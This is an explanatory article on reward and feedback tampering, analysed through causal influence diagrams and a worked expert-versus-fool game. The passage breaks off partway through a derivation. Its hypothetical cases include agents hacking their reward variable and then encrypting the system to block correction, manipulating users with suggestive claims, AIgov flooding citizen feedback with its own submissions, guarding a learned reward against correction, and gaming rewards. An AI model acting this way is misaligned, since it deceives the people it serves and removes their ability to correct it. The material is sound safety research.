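# Feedback Tampering Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams

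## Reward from human feedback, and how to read a causal influence diagram

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, with numerical rewards. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule that computes the right reward, so developers rely on human feedback instead. A person rates the agent's behavior, compares two samples of it or demonstrates the task, and a second program learns from this feedback what to reward. If the agent's actions can affect the person or the data the person supplies, the agent may get as much reward by changing the feedback as by doing the task well. Researchers call this feedback tampering.

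Causal influence diagrams are a notation for finding such possibilities before anyone trains the agent. A diagram shows what the agent decides, what information it has when it decides, what its objective measures, and how these affect one another. Everitt, Fox and colleagues write in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the approach is attractive because it captures some of the forces that shape behavior without requiring a full understanding of a system's internal workings. Everitt and Hutter (2019) applied the diagrams to tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which supplies the basic models.

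### States, actions and three kinds of reward

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. A reward function $R(s)$ attaches a number to each state. The agent's way of acting is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards over an episode (one complete run of $m$ steps) as large as possible:

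$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} R(S_t) \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

This kind of setup is a Markov decision process, which means the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The running example in Everitt and Hutter is a small grid on which the agent can move rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. If a ten-step episode has a diamond in the goal area from step 4 onward, the diamond contributes 7. A rock that arrives at step 6 and stays subtracts 5, so the total is 2. Walking toward a diamond earns no reward itself but is worth doing because it makes later reward possible, and all the incentives that matter for tampering are instrumental in this way.

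It helps to distinguish three kinds of reward in real systems, although the grid appears to have only one. The *intended reward* is the one that would encourage the task the user actually wants done. The *implemented reward function* is the rule, usually a program or a trained model, that computes the agent's reward at a given time. The *observed reward* is the number the agent actually receives. If the user wants diamonds and the program recognizes them by their glitter, broken glass also earns reward, so the implemented function departs from the intended reward even though nobody has interfered with it. An agent that could edit the program, feed its sensors false inputs or influence the people who train it could widen the gap by raising the observed reward without raising the intended one. An ordinary learning algorithm works from the observed reward and has no separate access to the intended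 one.

### A reward function that keeps learning

A user who watched the agent fill the goal area with broken glass would object. *Online reward modeling* puts that objection to use during learning. At each step the user may supply feedback data $D_t$. A reward model, $RM$, turns all the feedback so far into a set of reward parameters,

$$\Theta_t = RM(D_1, \dots, D_t),$$

and the agent receives the reward $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. In the grid, $\Theta_t$ would be just two numbers, the value of a diamond and the value of a rock.

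The feedback often consists of comparisons. The user sees two clips of behavior, one ending with a diamond in the goal area and one with a rock, and picks the first. Any parameters that value diamonds above rocks fit this choice, so a rock could still be worth −1 or +0.5. If the user then prefers an empty goal area to one with a rock, the value of a rock must be negative. The reward model's parameters are fitted to explain as many of these choices as possible. Demonstrations, verbal instructions and advice about the value of particular actions can also serve as feedback. Everitt and Hutter note that all of these may be more reliable, and need less data, than asking a person to type in a number at every step.

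The agent optimizes the current estimate of the reward while new feedback revises that estimate. This makes the method attractive, because when the agent finds a way to score well that the user dislikes, the user can say so and the strategy stops scoring well. If developers trained the reward model once and then froze it, it would keep rewarding that strategy. The drawback is that later rewards depend on later feedback, which depends on what the agent has done in the meantime, including whether it has left the user able to give any.

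### Drawing the diagram

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Howard and Matheson developed them in the 1980s to help people make decisions. In the causal version, arrows must stand for real causal effects, a requirement taken from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the diagrams to predict what a trained system will do.

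A causal influence diagram has three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, represent the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes. All other nodes are chance nodes, usually circles. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses these three kinds.

Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often dotted, which means that the agent knows the value of the node it starts from when making the decision. The policy can depend only on nodes with such a link. Arrows may never form a loop.

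A three-step decision process shows how this works. Write the states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ in a row, put the rewards $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$ beneath them as utility nodes, and place the decisions $A_1$ and $A_2$ in the gaps between the states. There is no third action, because nothing after it would count. Then add the arrows:

- $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3$, together with $A_1 \to S_2$ and $A_2 \to S_3$, since each new state depends on the old state and the action;
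- $S_1 \to R_1$, $S_2 \to R_2$ and $S_3 \to R_3$, since each state determines its reward;
- the information links $S_1 \to A_1$ and $S_2 \to A_2$, since the agent sees the current state before acting.

Real episodes are far longer, but three steps are enough for an early action to affect a later one, and they keep the diagram readable. The diagram contains no numbers, so the arrow $A_1 \to S_2$ shows that the first action can affect the second state, but not how much or in which direction. A full model adds a probability distribution for every node except the decisions, which the policy determines.

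Online reward modeling needs additional nodes for the parameters $\Theta_*$ of the intended reward and for each piece of feedback $D_t$. $\Theta_*$ has an arrow to each $D_t because what the user wants affects what the user says. Each state $S_t$ also has an arrow to $D_t$, because what the user says depends on the situation. The feedback received so far has arrows to the reward $R_t$, by way of the reward model, and information links to the agent's decisions. There is no arrow directly from $\Theta_*$ to any reward, so what the user wants affects the agent's reward only through the feedback.

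### From arrows to incentives

A directed path in a causal influence diagram is a route that follows the arrows forward. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence a node $X$ only if $X$ lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a utility node. Otherwise, either the agent cannot affect $X$, or affecting $X$ would not change its utility.

In the three-step process, $S_2$ passes the test because it lies on the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. $S_1$ fails because no action can affect it, even though a better starting state would raise the agent's reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with chess. A chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but if none of its moves can cause one, that benefit doesn't help us predict how it will play. The reward-modeling diagram also has the path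 $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$, so the agent may also have reason to influence the user's feedback.

A second rule is that if every path from $X$ to utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only incentive to influence $X$ is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. Suppose the system can first decide whether to update the tracker's firmware. An update that made the count more accurate would lead to a better recommendation, so the system has an incentive to make it. It has no incentive to inflate the count, because the count affects fitness only through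 the recommendation, and a false count makes the recommendation worse. Physical activity, by contrast, has its own arrow to fitness, so a system able to change it would have an incentive to push it in a particular direction.

Everitt and Hutter reserve the term "tampering incentive" for directional incentives of this kind where the agent can also exert the influence. The information rule applies only if the later actions are the agent's own. If a path runs through the actions of another agent with a different objective, the first agent may benefit greatly from steering those actions with false information. For this purpose, an agent whose reward function changes partway through an episode can count as two agents.

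An information link is idle if, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, the observed node carries no further information about the utilities that the decision can affect. One should cut idle links before looking for paths. Suppose the calorie system also receives an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so an optimal recommendation can ignore it. The agent therefore has no reason to influence the estimate, even though the diagram shows a path from it to fitness. The standard general test for idle links is d-separation, from the theory of causal graphs.

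All of these rules are better at ruling out an instrumental goal than at establishing one. If the diagram is right and there is no path, there is no instrumental goal, whatever the numbers turn out to be. A path shows only that some choice of numbers would create one. A path also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which deals with human power to override an AI system, points out that an agent's honest conduct and its manipulation both reach a human decision through what the human observes. The path test therefore flags both. The analysis can also wrongly rule out an instrumental goal if the designer left a causal route out of the diagram.

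### The formal definition

Everitt and colleagues (2021) formalize the idea of an "instrumental goal" as an *instrumental control incentive*. The definition needs a slightly richer model, in which every node except the decision is a fixed function of its parents and its own random term. We can then hold the random terms fixed and ask what would have happened if the agent had decided otherwise.

Let $D$ be the decision (here a decision, not a piece of feedback), let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of the utilities, and let $\mathbf{pa}^D$ be what the agent observes before deciding. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have taken under an alternative decision $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ takes that value while the agent's actual decision stays in force everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

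$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \;\middle|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\right] \neq 0$$

for some alternative $d$. (The 2021 statement leaves the last clause implicit; Carey and colleagues had spelled it out a year earlier.) In words: keep the agent's best decision, but let $X$ turn out as a different decision would have made it. If expected utility changes, then influencing $X$ was part of how the decision achieved its result.

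The path rule follows as a theorem. If there is no directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, then either $D$ cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$, or $X$ cannot affect utility. In both cases, replacing $X$ with $X_d$ makes an expected difference of zero. For the converse, take any diagram that does have such a path. Let every variable be 0 or 1, let each node on the path copy the one before it, and set all the others to 0. Utility now equals the decision, so the best policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, utility falls to 0. At least one model that fits the diagram therefore contains the incentive, so no test based only on the arrows could rule out the incentive in more diagrams.

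The theorem covers diagrams with a single decision, but one can apply it more widely by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or by fixing the policies for later actions in advance. A more serious limitation is that the definition covers only *optimal* policies. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a real agent's behavior also depends on its training algorithm, its data and luck; they study incentives as a guide to behavior in the limit of increasing capability. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit or suffer from control over the variable, from an intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

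### A recommender and its users' opinions

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that picks a series of posts to show a user. Its designers want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests, without making the user more predictable by showing them polarizing material.

The decision node is the choice of posts, and the utility node is clicks. The user's original opinions have arrows to a model of those opinions, which the system can consult, and to the user's later, influenced opinions. The choice of posts has arrows to clicks and to the influenced opinions, which also have an arrow to clicks. Because a path runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions.

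A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, an essay about this example, gives numbers for the incentive. The system lines up five posts, and after each one the user either clicks through to the next or leaves. A post about cats gets a click 50% of the time. A post about pandas gets one only 40% of the time, but a user who clicks on it comes to like pandas and clicks on every panda post after that. Five cat posts yield 0.97 clicks on average (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on). Five panda posts yield 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a system that maximizes clicks shows pandas. To apply the definition, we keep the panda posts but give the user the opinion of pandas that a run of cat posts would have left. Each panda post is then back at 40%, and the expected total drops from 2 to 0.66, so most of the expected clicks came from the change of opinion.

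Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to reward the system for the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's *original* opinions, instead of the actual number of clicks. In the new diagram, the posts still affect the influenced opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the utility node. In the panda case, the new objective values five panda posts at 0.66 and five cat posts at 0.97, so the system shows cats and gives up about half of the clicks it could have had. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops the same idea into a general method for leaving chosen paths out of what an agent optimizes.

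A path in the diagram does not prove an incentive. In this example, if clicking on one panda post had no effect on later clicks, five panda posts would be worth 0.66 under the original objective too. The system would show cats, and the user's opinion of pandas would not affect that choice, even though the diagram would be the same.

The redesign is harder to implement than to draw, because the prediction has to be about the user as they were before the posts, and ordinary click data already contains the effects of earlier posts. Carey and colleagues suggest learning the prediction from data in which each user sees only one post. The commenter who gave the panda example accepts that this would work but notes that it severely limits the useful training data and might make recommendations much worse.

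Even a perfect prediction would not protect the user's opinions. If panda posts drew a first click 60% of the time instead of 40%, the redesigned objective would value five of them at 1.38, more than the cat posts, and the system would win users over to pandas as a side effect. Armstrong and Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raise a related worry using the example of a mobile game. A matchmaking system can pit a new player against a stronger opponent with a flashy, expensive sword, so that the player blames the defeat on the sword and buys one. Predicting purchases from the player's original ranking of the items removes the reward for distorting that ranking. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game, which still affects predicted purchases. Armstrong argues that when the protected variable carries information about other variables that still affect the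 objective, the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected one. The researchers behind the diagrams agreed that an agent may influence a variable without having an incentive to control it. They had called the concept a "control incentive", and Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain that they added "instrumental" to distinguish it from control that arises as a side effect.

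## Tampering with the reward function and tampering with the feedback

In the recommender and the mobile game, the objective never changes. A click counts the same at the end of the episode as at the beginning, and the system can change only the users who click. Everitt and Hutter built two models in which the objective can change as well. The agent can alter the rule that computes its reward in one model, and the data from which a reward model learns that rule in the other. The diagrams look similar, and by 2021 the researchers were using one name for both problems. But it matters which model describes a given system, because an agent that guards its reward function against change may be behaving well in one and is behaving badly in the other.

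### A reward function that sits in the environment

A program that computes rewards has to run somewhere, and for a robot in the real world that computer is part of the environment. Everitt and Hutter represent this in the grid of rocks and diamonds by adding two special tiles, one for the value of a diamond and one for the value of a rock. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t = \Theta_t^{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_t^{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

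Each parameter is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent steps on its tile. At the start, a diamond is worth +1 and a rock −1, which is what the user wants. If the goal area contains one diamond and one rock, they cancel out and the agent earns 0 per step. After the agent steps on the rock tile, the same two objects earn it 2 per step, although the intended reward is still 0. The agent therefore earns the most by stepping on the rock tile and then filling the goal area with both rocks and diamonds.

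To draw this, we split the state into two nodes. $S_t$ stands for the agent's position and all the ordinary objects, and $\Theta_t$ for the two reward parameters. Both have arrows to $R_t$. The user would like the agent to earn its reward along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by moving things around. The tampering path is $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, and because a flipped tile stays flipped, there is also $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3 \to R_3$. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the sum of the rewards, and nothing in that sum favors one route over the other. (If the reward function already gave every state the maximum, there would be nothing to gain by changing it.)

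The diagram has no arrow from $\Theta_t$ to the next ordinary state, so the parameters affect how a state is rewarded but not what happens next. This assumption holds in the grid. It fails where other agents can read an agent's reward function and respond to it, because the agent may then get a better bargain by changing the function.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tried a variant based on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where words in the environment state some of the rules and the player can push them around. The words at first reward diamonds, but the grid holds more rocks than diamonds, so the agent earns more if it pushes the reward word to make rocks count instead and then collects them. A standard reinforcement learner quickly discovered this. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find a short path to tampering, but not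 how often it would find a long one, because the designers had put the reward word within a few steps of the agent.

Outside the grid, Everitt and Hutter mention a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use it to set its own score. In their most developed example, which is hypothetical, a program that administers a computer system is tracing a suspicious process when it finds a variable in memory that matches its own reward almost perfectly. It can raise its reward far beyond the normal range by changing the variable. It then starts to encrypt the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the reward again. The program overwrites the reward function's output rather than changing the function itself, but Everitt and Hutter count both as reward-function tampering.

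### A reward model that learns from people

In the feedback example, two advisers, an expert and a fool, replace the tiles. The user values diamonds and rocks at either +1 or −1 each, set at random before the episode starts and unknown to the agent. The agent receives the true values if it walks to the expert, and +1 for both if it walks to the fool, who is happy with anything. The reward model is naive in that it treats every answer as correct.

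With one diamond and one rock within reach, the agent can earn an average of 1 per step from the expert's answers, since each object has an even chance of being worth collecting. It can always earn 2 from the fool's answers, but the intended reward for collecting both objects averages 0. So the agent does better by its own measure if it goes to the fool, while the user does worse.

The incentive to tamper with feedback comes from the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$ in the diagram of online reward modeling. The action moves the agent, the agent's position determines who answers, and the answer determines what earns reward. Here too there is one exception. If the reward model ignored the user's feedback, the agent would have no reason to influence that feedback, but such a model would be useless.

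Unlike the tile model, this diagram has an arrow from the intended reward $\Theta_*$ into $D_2$, so an honest answer gives the system new information about the user's wishes. In the tile model, the user's wishes went into the initial setting of the tiles, and later flips add no information about them. A change in the reward parameters is therefore suspicious in the tile grid, but it is intended in the feedback grid if it comes from honest answers.

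Everitt and Hutter give several examples of changes that have the wrong cause. In one, a robot that finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds assures its user that people who choose rocks will enjoy luxury in the afterlife, then asks which to collect. The user says rocks, and may well mean it. Nobody has hacked anything, but the robot could have predicted the answer before asking. The reward model still records it as a preference.

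In another example, a city called AItopia lets a system named AIgov run its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. AIgov learns what citizens want from preferences they submit through a web page. While trying to improve the page, AIgov discovers that it can submit any number of preferences itself. It soon submits approval for everything it does, including these submissions, and the citizens' preferences count for less and less. In a cruder example, a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, and the robot learns to press the button by banging its head against a wall.

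AIgov and the head-banging robot interfere with the channel that carries the feedback, while the suggestive question influences the person who gives it. A secure login that admitted only citizens might have stopped AIgov, but it would not stop the suggestive question, because the answer still comes from the right person, through the right channel, in the right format. It also would not stop some of the other tampering on Everitt and Hutter's list, such as an agent giving its user false memories of its good deeds so that the user will reward them.

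### Three kinds of tampering, or two

The August 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper divides reward tampering into three kinds: tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with the reward function's input, such as a camera image. The 2021 version, which adds Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, has only two kinds because it treats feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering. It defines reward-function tampering as a breach of "intended-RF conditions" (RF stands for reward function), which are roughly the conditions under which the designers mean the reward function to be set or updated.

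There is a good case for merging reward function tampering and feedback tampering. The 2019 diagram of reward modeling leaves out the parameters that the reward model infers from the feedback, although the feedback affects reward only through them. An appendix to the same paper draws these parameters as separate nodes, and the path becomes $A_1 \to S_2 \to D_2 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. In this version, feedback tampering is a less direct way of changing $\Theta_2$. Some cases are also hard to classify. If an agent breaks into the computer that stores the user's comparisons and rewrites them, this could count as tampering with either the feedback or the reward function. The distinction matters little to the user, who ends up with a reward function that rewards the wrong things in either case.

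A definition that refers to conditions can also distinguish asking the expert, which the designers hoped for, from asking the fool, which is tampering. The diagram's arrows cannot distinguish them, because both follow the same path and change the reward parameters. If the conditions require the parameters to come from someone who knows what the user wants, only asking the fool violates them.

The definition is hard to apply because somebody has to write the conditions down. For a program, it may be enough to say that only the developers may edit it. For a person, the conditions would have to distinguish an honest explanation of a plan from a slanted one, and a neutral question from a leading one. I think the definition correctly identifies the problem but doesn't make it easier to solve.

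The argument for treating reward function tampering and feedback tampering as separate categories is that the choice of remedy differs between them. Everitt and Hutter compare two designs that judge future plans by the current reward function. One design protects that function from changes, and the other is indifferent to them. When the reward function is in the environment, they find the choice unclear because each design has its own advantages. When a reward model learns from people, they find the choice easy and reject the design that protects the current function.

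*Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, a later post by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, draws the distinction in yet another way. It treats influence on the person giving feedback as a kind of reward misspecification, in which people give good ratings to situations that don't benefit them. Some of these ratings are mistakes, as when a rater approves a credible-sounding summary that misses the key points. Others result from covert influence on the rater's preferences or mood. Both produce equally bad rewards, which is a reason to treat them together, but only covert influence requires the agent to change the person. The post's diagram shows this by placing the human's preferences on the path from the agent's behavior to the feedback.

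### What a designer can hold fixed

A reward function is usually a program, so designers can let the agent query it for the reward of any state without first visiting that state. In the tile grid, designers only need to give the agent the reward formula and tell it which tiles hold the parameters. The agent can then score its plans with the current parameter values, so flipping the rock tile would not raise a plan's score.

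Designers can also try to isolate or encrypt the program. Everitt and Hutter do not expect these protections to hold against an agent of ever greater ability, but nothing is lost by trying. Designers cannot isolate a human evaluator in the same way because, as Ward and colleagues point out, people have to observe the agent's behavior before they can evaluate it. The behavior can therefore always influence the evaluation in some way, and blocking that influence would also cut off the feedback.

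An agent can query a reward *model*, since that is a program too, and hold its current version fixed while planning. But the current version contains only what the user has said so far. An agent that foresees how a new reward function would redirect its later actions has a reason to keep the current version in place, and if it did, the user could never correct the model.

In the tile grid, the same protective tendency can be useful. An agent that keeps accidents and hostile outsiders from changing the tiles is protecting the reward function the user asked for. But the user may have set the tiles wrongly and want to change them. Everitt and Hutter observe that an agent can both protect its objective and accept correction only if it can recognize which changes come from the user. That test is not enough for feedback, because the change that follows the suggestive question does come from the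 user but is still the result of tampering.

Their definition of a tampering incentive reflects the same difference, because it covers incentives to *change* a variable but not to preserve one. An agent that guards the tiles preserves $\Theta_t$, so it is not tampering. But an agent that wants to preserve a learned reward function must stop the user from giving feedback they would otherwise give, which changes $D_t$ and therefore counts as tampering.

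Abram Demski had made a similar distinction in 2018, using the word "wireheading" for an agent's interference with the source of its own reward. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, the "easy problem" is that agents which predict their reward and maximize the prediction have an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward. Demski describes a solution from Daniel Dewey, the observation-utility agent, which assesses plans with its present utility function instead of predicting that function's later output. The "hard problem" remains if the utility function is supposed to express how much a human likes a plan, because someone has to define that liking, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Everitt and Hutter identify reward-function tampering with the easy problem and feedback tampering with the hard one.

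The match is good but not exact, because the hard problem is wider than feedback tampering. One of the feedback examples from 2019 is an agent that invents a drug to make people happy and likely to approve of anything. If their approval trains the reward model, this is feedback tampering. But if a finished reward function already rewards user happiness, the drug increases reward through the state of the world alone, without changing any feedback. An agent that scores plans with its current reward function would still have an incentive to supply it. Demski describes one way around the hard problem, which is to have agents maximize human approval of each individual action instead of planning for approval overall. That raises the questions of whether to trust a learned model of what people approve and how such an agent could compete with one that plans ahead.

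### Gaming the reward and fooling its input

An agent can also score well while serving the user badly without changing any part of the reward process. This is called reward gaming. The broken glass that glitters like diamonds is one example. In another, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found that it could score higher by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets than by finishing the race. Everitt and colleagues distinguish gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from tampering, where it actively changes the function.

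Everitt and Hutter adapt an example of gaming from a standard textbook, in which a designer chooses a reward function for an elevator. If the reward penalizes only waiting time, the highest-scoring elevator picks people up promptly and never lets them off. If it penalizes the sum of waiting and travel time, the elevator neglects the upper floors at busy times. Penalizing the square of that sum produces sensible service, but the designer had to see each failure before correcting it. Online reward modeling leaves such corrections to the users. Keeping the reward function open to change reduces gaming, but it also makes feedback tampering possible.

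Input tampering gives the reward function false information about the state of the world without changing the function or its training. In Everitt and Hutter's grid example, the reward function receives only the nine tiles on and around the agent. Two special tiles add a fake diamond or a fake rock to that view, and the fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera. The agent gets the most reward by covering all nine tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Since it relies on the same camera, it has to memorize the way there first. With $\Theta^O_t$ for the camera setting and $O_t$ for the image, the path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

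In theory, holding the camera's setting fixed in the agent's calculations would solve this, as with the reward parameters. In practice, the relation between the world and a camera image is usually far too complex for designers to write down, whereas the reward program is on a nearby computer. Everitt and Hutter therefore favor Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to attach rewards to the agent's beliefs about the state instead of to the image. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its camera would then earn no reward for it, because the agent does not believe there is a diamond behind the picture.

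Demski examines the same move with a system that learns from examples what it means to build a bridge. If its goal is defined by a classifier of camera images, the system can satisfy it by playing itself a video of a bridge being built. Trainers can add such videos as negative examples, but they cannot foresee every trick. A classifier that works on the system's model of the world would reject the video because there is no bridge, but it might still learn the wrong concept. People labeled the training examples, so "the situations that people labeled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the data at least as well as "building a bridge", and more labels cannot distinguish the two. This error can occur even if every label is honest. It comes from what the system infers from the feedback, so protecting the feedback from tampering would not remove it.

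The boundaries between these categories depend on what counts as part of the reward function. Everitt and Hutter classify one real case as input tampering. A robot hand was trained to grasp an object, but instead positioned itself so that it only looked to a human as if it were holding the object. This is input tampering if the human is part of the reward function and receives the deceptive view as input. If the human's judgments are data used to train a separate reward model, the same behavior corrupts the feedback.

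## A worked example: asking the expert or the fool

How much an agent gains from bad feedback depends on how much work the feedback saves it. We can calculate this gain exactly in Everitt and Hutter's grid with two advisers, and an appendix to the 2019 version of their paper reduces the grid to a game small enough to work through by hand.

In the grid, the rocks, the diamond and the goal area lie above a stretch of wall, and the expert and the fool stand below it. The feedback on each kind of object starts at 0, so nothing earns reward until the agent has visited one of the advisers. With one diamond and one rock within reach, the averages of 1 per step from the expert and 2 from the fool cover four equally likely kinds of user:

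| The user wants | Reward after asking the expert | Observed reward after asking the fool | Intended reward after asking the fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the diamond | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the rock | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Apart from walking distance, the fool's answer never earns the agent less than the expert's, so the agent doesn't need to guess what the user wants before deciding whom to ask. It gains most from asking the fool when the user wants neither object, which is also when the user loses most. If the user wants both, asking the fool does no harm, so a developer who tested the agent only with such users would see nothing wrong.

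### Three states and two actions

In the smaller game, the agent stays in one place and has four possible actions: ask the expert, ask the fool, collect a rock or look for a diamond. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. Everitt and Hutter set these rules:

- The agent always succeeds in collecting a rock, but finds a diamond only 25% of the time.
- The expert names the object the user wants, and the fool always says "rock".
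- A step earns 1 if the agent has just collected the object named in the latest answer, and 0 otherwise.

An episode has three states and two actions. It begins with the expert's answer, so the agent knows what the user wants before it does anything. Suppose the answer is "diamond". The first state earns nothing, since the agent hasn't collected anything yet. If the agent then looks for a diamond twice, its expected reward is

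$$0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.$$

If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, the latest answer is "rock" when the rock arrives, and its reward is

$$0 + 0 + 1 = 1.$$

No other pair of actions yields as much observed reward, so a standard reinforcement learner asks the fool, even though the intended reward for that plan is 0. With any of the remedies that Everitt and Hutter propose, the agent values the plan at 0 and favors diamonds, provided the remedy's assumptions hold.

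The formal definition of an incentive confirms that the reward comes from the changed feedback. Keep both actions, but let the feedback at the second step be what it would have been if the agent had looked for a diamond, which is no feedback at all. The expert's "diamond" is then still the latest answer, so the rock earns nothing and the total drops from 1 to 0. (If the agent could change its second action in response, it would look for a diamond and expect 0.25.)

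If the expert says "rock" at the start, the agent has no reason to visit the fool, because collecting two rocks earns 2 and the visit would waste a step. Across both kinds of user, an agent that always follows the expert averages 1.25 in both observed and intended reward. The standard agent averages 1.5 in observed reward but 1 in intended reward, so judging the two by observed reward would favor the standard agent even though it earns less of the intended reward.

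Unlike the fool in the grid, this one approves only of rocks. Rocks are easier to get, so the agent still has an incentive to ask the fool rather than the expert. The robot that asked its user a suggestive question about the afterlife also had an incentive to seek feedback that was easier to satisfy.

### Longer episodes and harder tasks

Now let the episode have $m$ states, and let each search for a diamond succeed with probability $p$. An agent that looks for diamonds throughout makes $m-1$ attempts and expects $p(m-1)$. An agent that starts with the fool spends one step on the visit and collects a rock on each of the remaining $m-2$. The fool is the better choice when

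$$m - 2 > p(m-1), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad (1-p)(m-1) > 1.$$

In the second form, $1-p$ is the average advantage of a rock over a search for a diamond, and the 1 on the right is the rock that the agent gives up by spending a step on the visit. A longer episode gives the agent more steps to make up for that loss. With $p = 0.25$ and ten states, visiting the fool is worth 8 and searching for diamonds is worth 2.25. With a hundred states, they are worth 98 and 24.75. A harder task has a similar effect, since a lower $p$ increases the gain from each step after the visit. The next table shows how long an episode must be for the visit to be worthwhile.

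| Chance of finding a diamond | Shortest episode in which the fool wins | Observed reward with the fool | Expected reward from diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 states | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 4 states | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 12 states | 10 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 102 states | 100 | 99.99 |

The fool can win unless diamonds are certain. A small gain for the agent can also come with a large loss for the user. In the 90% row, the agent earns an extra 0.1 by visiting the fool, and the user loses 9.9 in intended reward.

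Persuading a real person would usually take more than one step. If it takes $k$ steps, the condition becomes $(1-p)(m-1) > k$, so with $p = 0.25$, ten steps of persuasion would still be worthwhile in an episode of 15 states. The persuasion doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose the fool says "rock" only some of the time and otherwise repeats the expert's answer. In a ten-state episode with $p = 0.25$, one visit is worthwhile if the chance of hearing "rock" is above 1 in 24.

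Quick correction helps less than one might expect. If the expert overruled the fool after a single rock, the agent would still have earned 1 in two steps, compared with an expected 0.5 from two searches for a diamond. It could then go back to the fool and repeat this.

### When a possible incentive becomes a likely one

These calculations assume that the agent knows what the fool will say and that its reward will follow the fool's answer. A real agent would have to learn both. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would learn them.

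The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* presents their main thought experiment for general readers. The experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward. This removes the usual difficulty of judging the world correctly, but the agent still has two possible explanations for its past rewards, which could have matched either the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Since the two numbers have always been the same, the agent can't determine which explanation is right from any amount of past data.

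An agent could test the two explanations by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward would then match the paper, which would refute the explanation based on the box. No experiment could refute the explanation based on the camera, because the number reaches the agent only through the camera. The agent would then maximize the number the camera records.

Covering the camera is input tampering, but the argument also applies to feedback. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replaces the box with a person at a computer who reports how satisfied they are. The agent can then attribute its reward either to the person's satisfaction or to whatever arrives through the computer.

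In the small game, an agent that has only ever asked the expert faces the same ambiguity. Its reward may depend on what the user wants or on what the latest answer names. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock would settle the question. If the rock earns 1, the agent can continue with rocks and collect $m-2$ in total. If it earns 0, the agent has lost two steps and returns to diamonds with $m-3$ attempts left. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent assigns to the explanation based on the latest answer. The test is worthwhile when

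$$w(m-2) + (1-w)\,p(m-3) > p(m-1).$$

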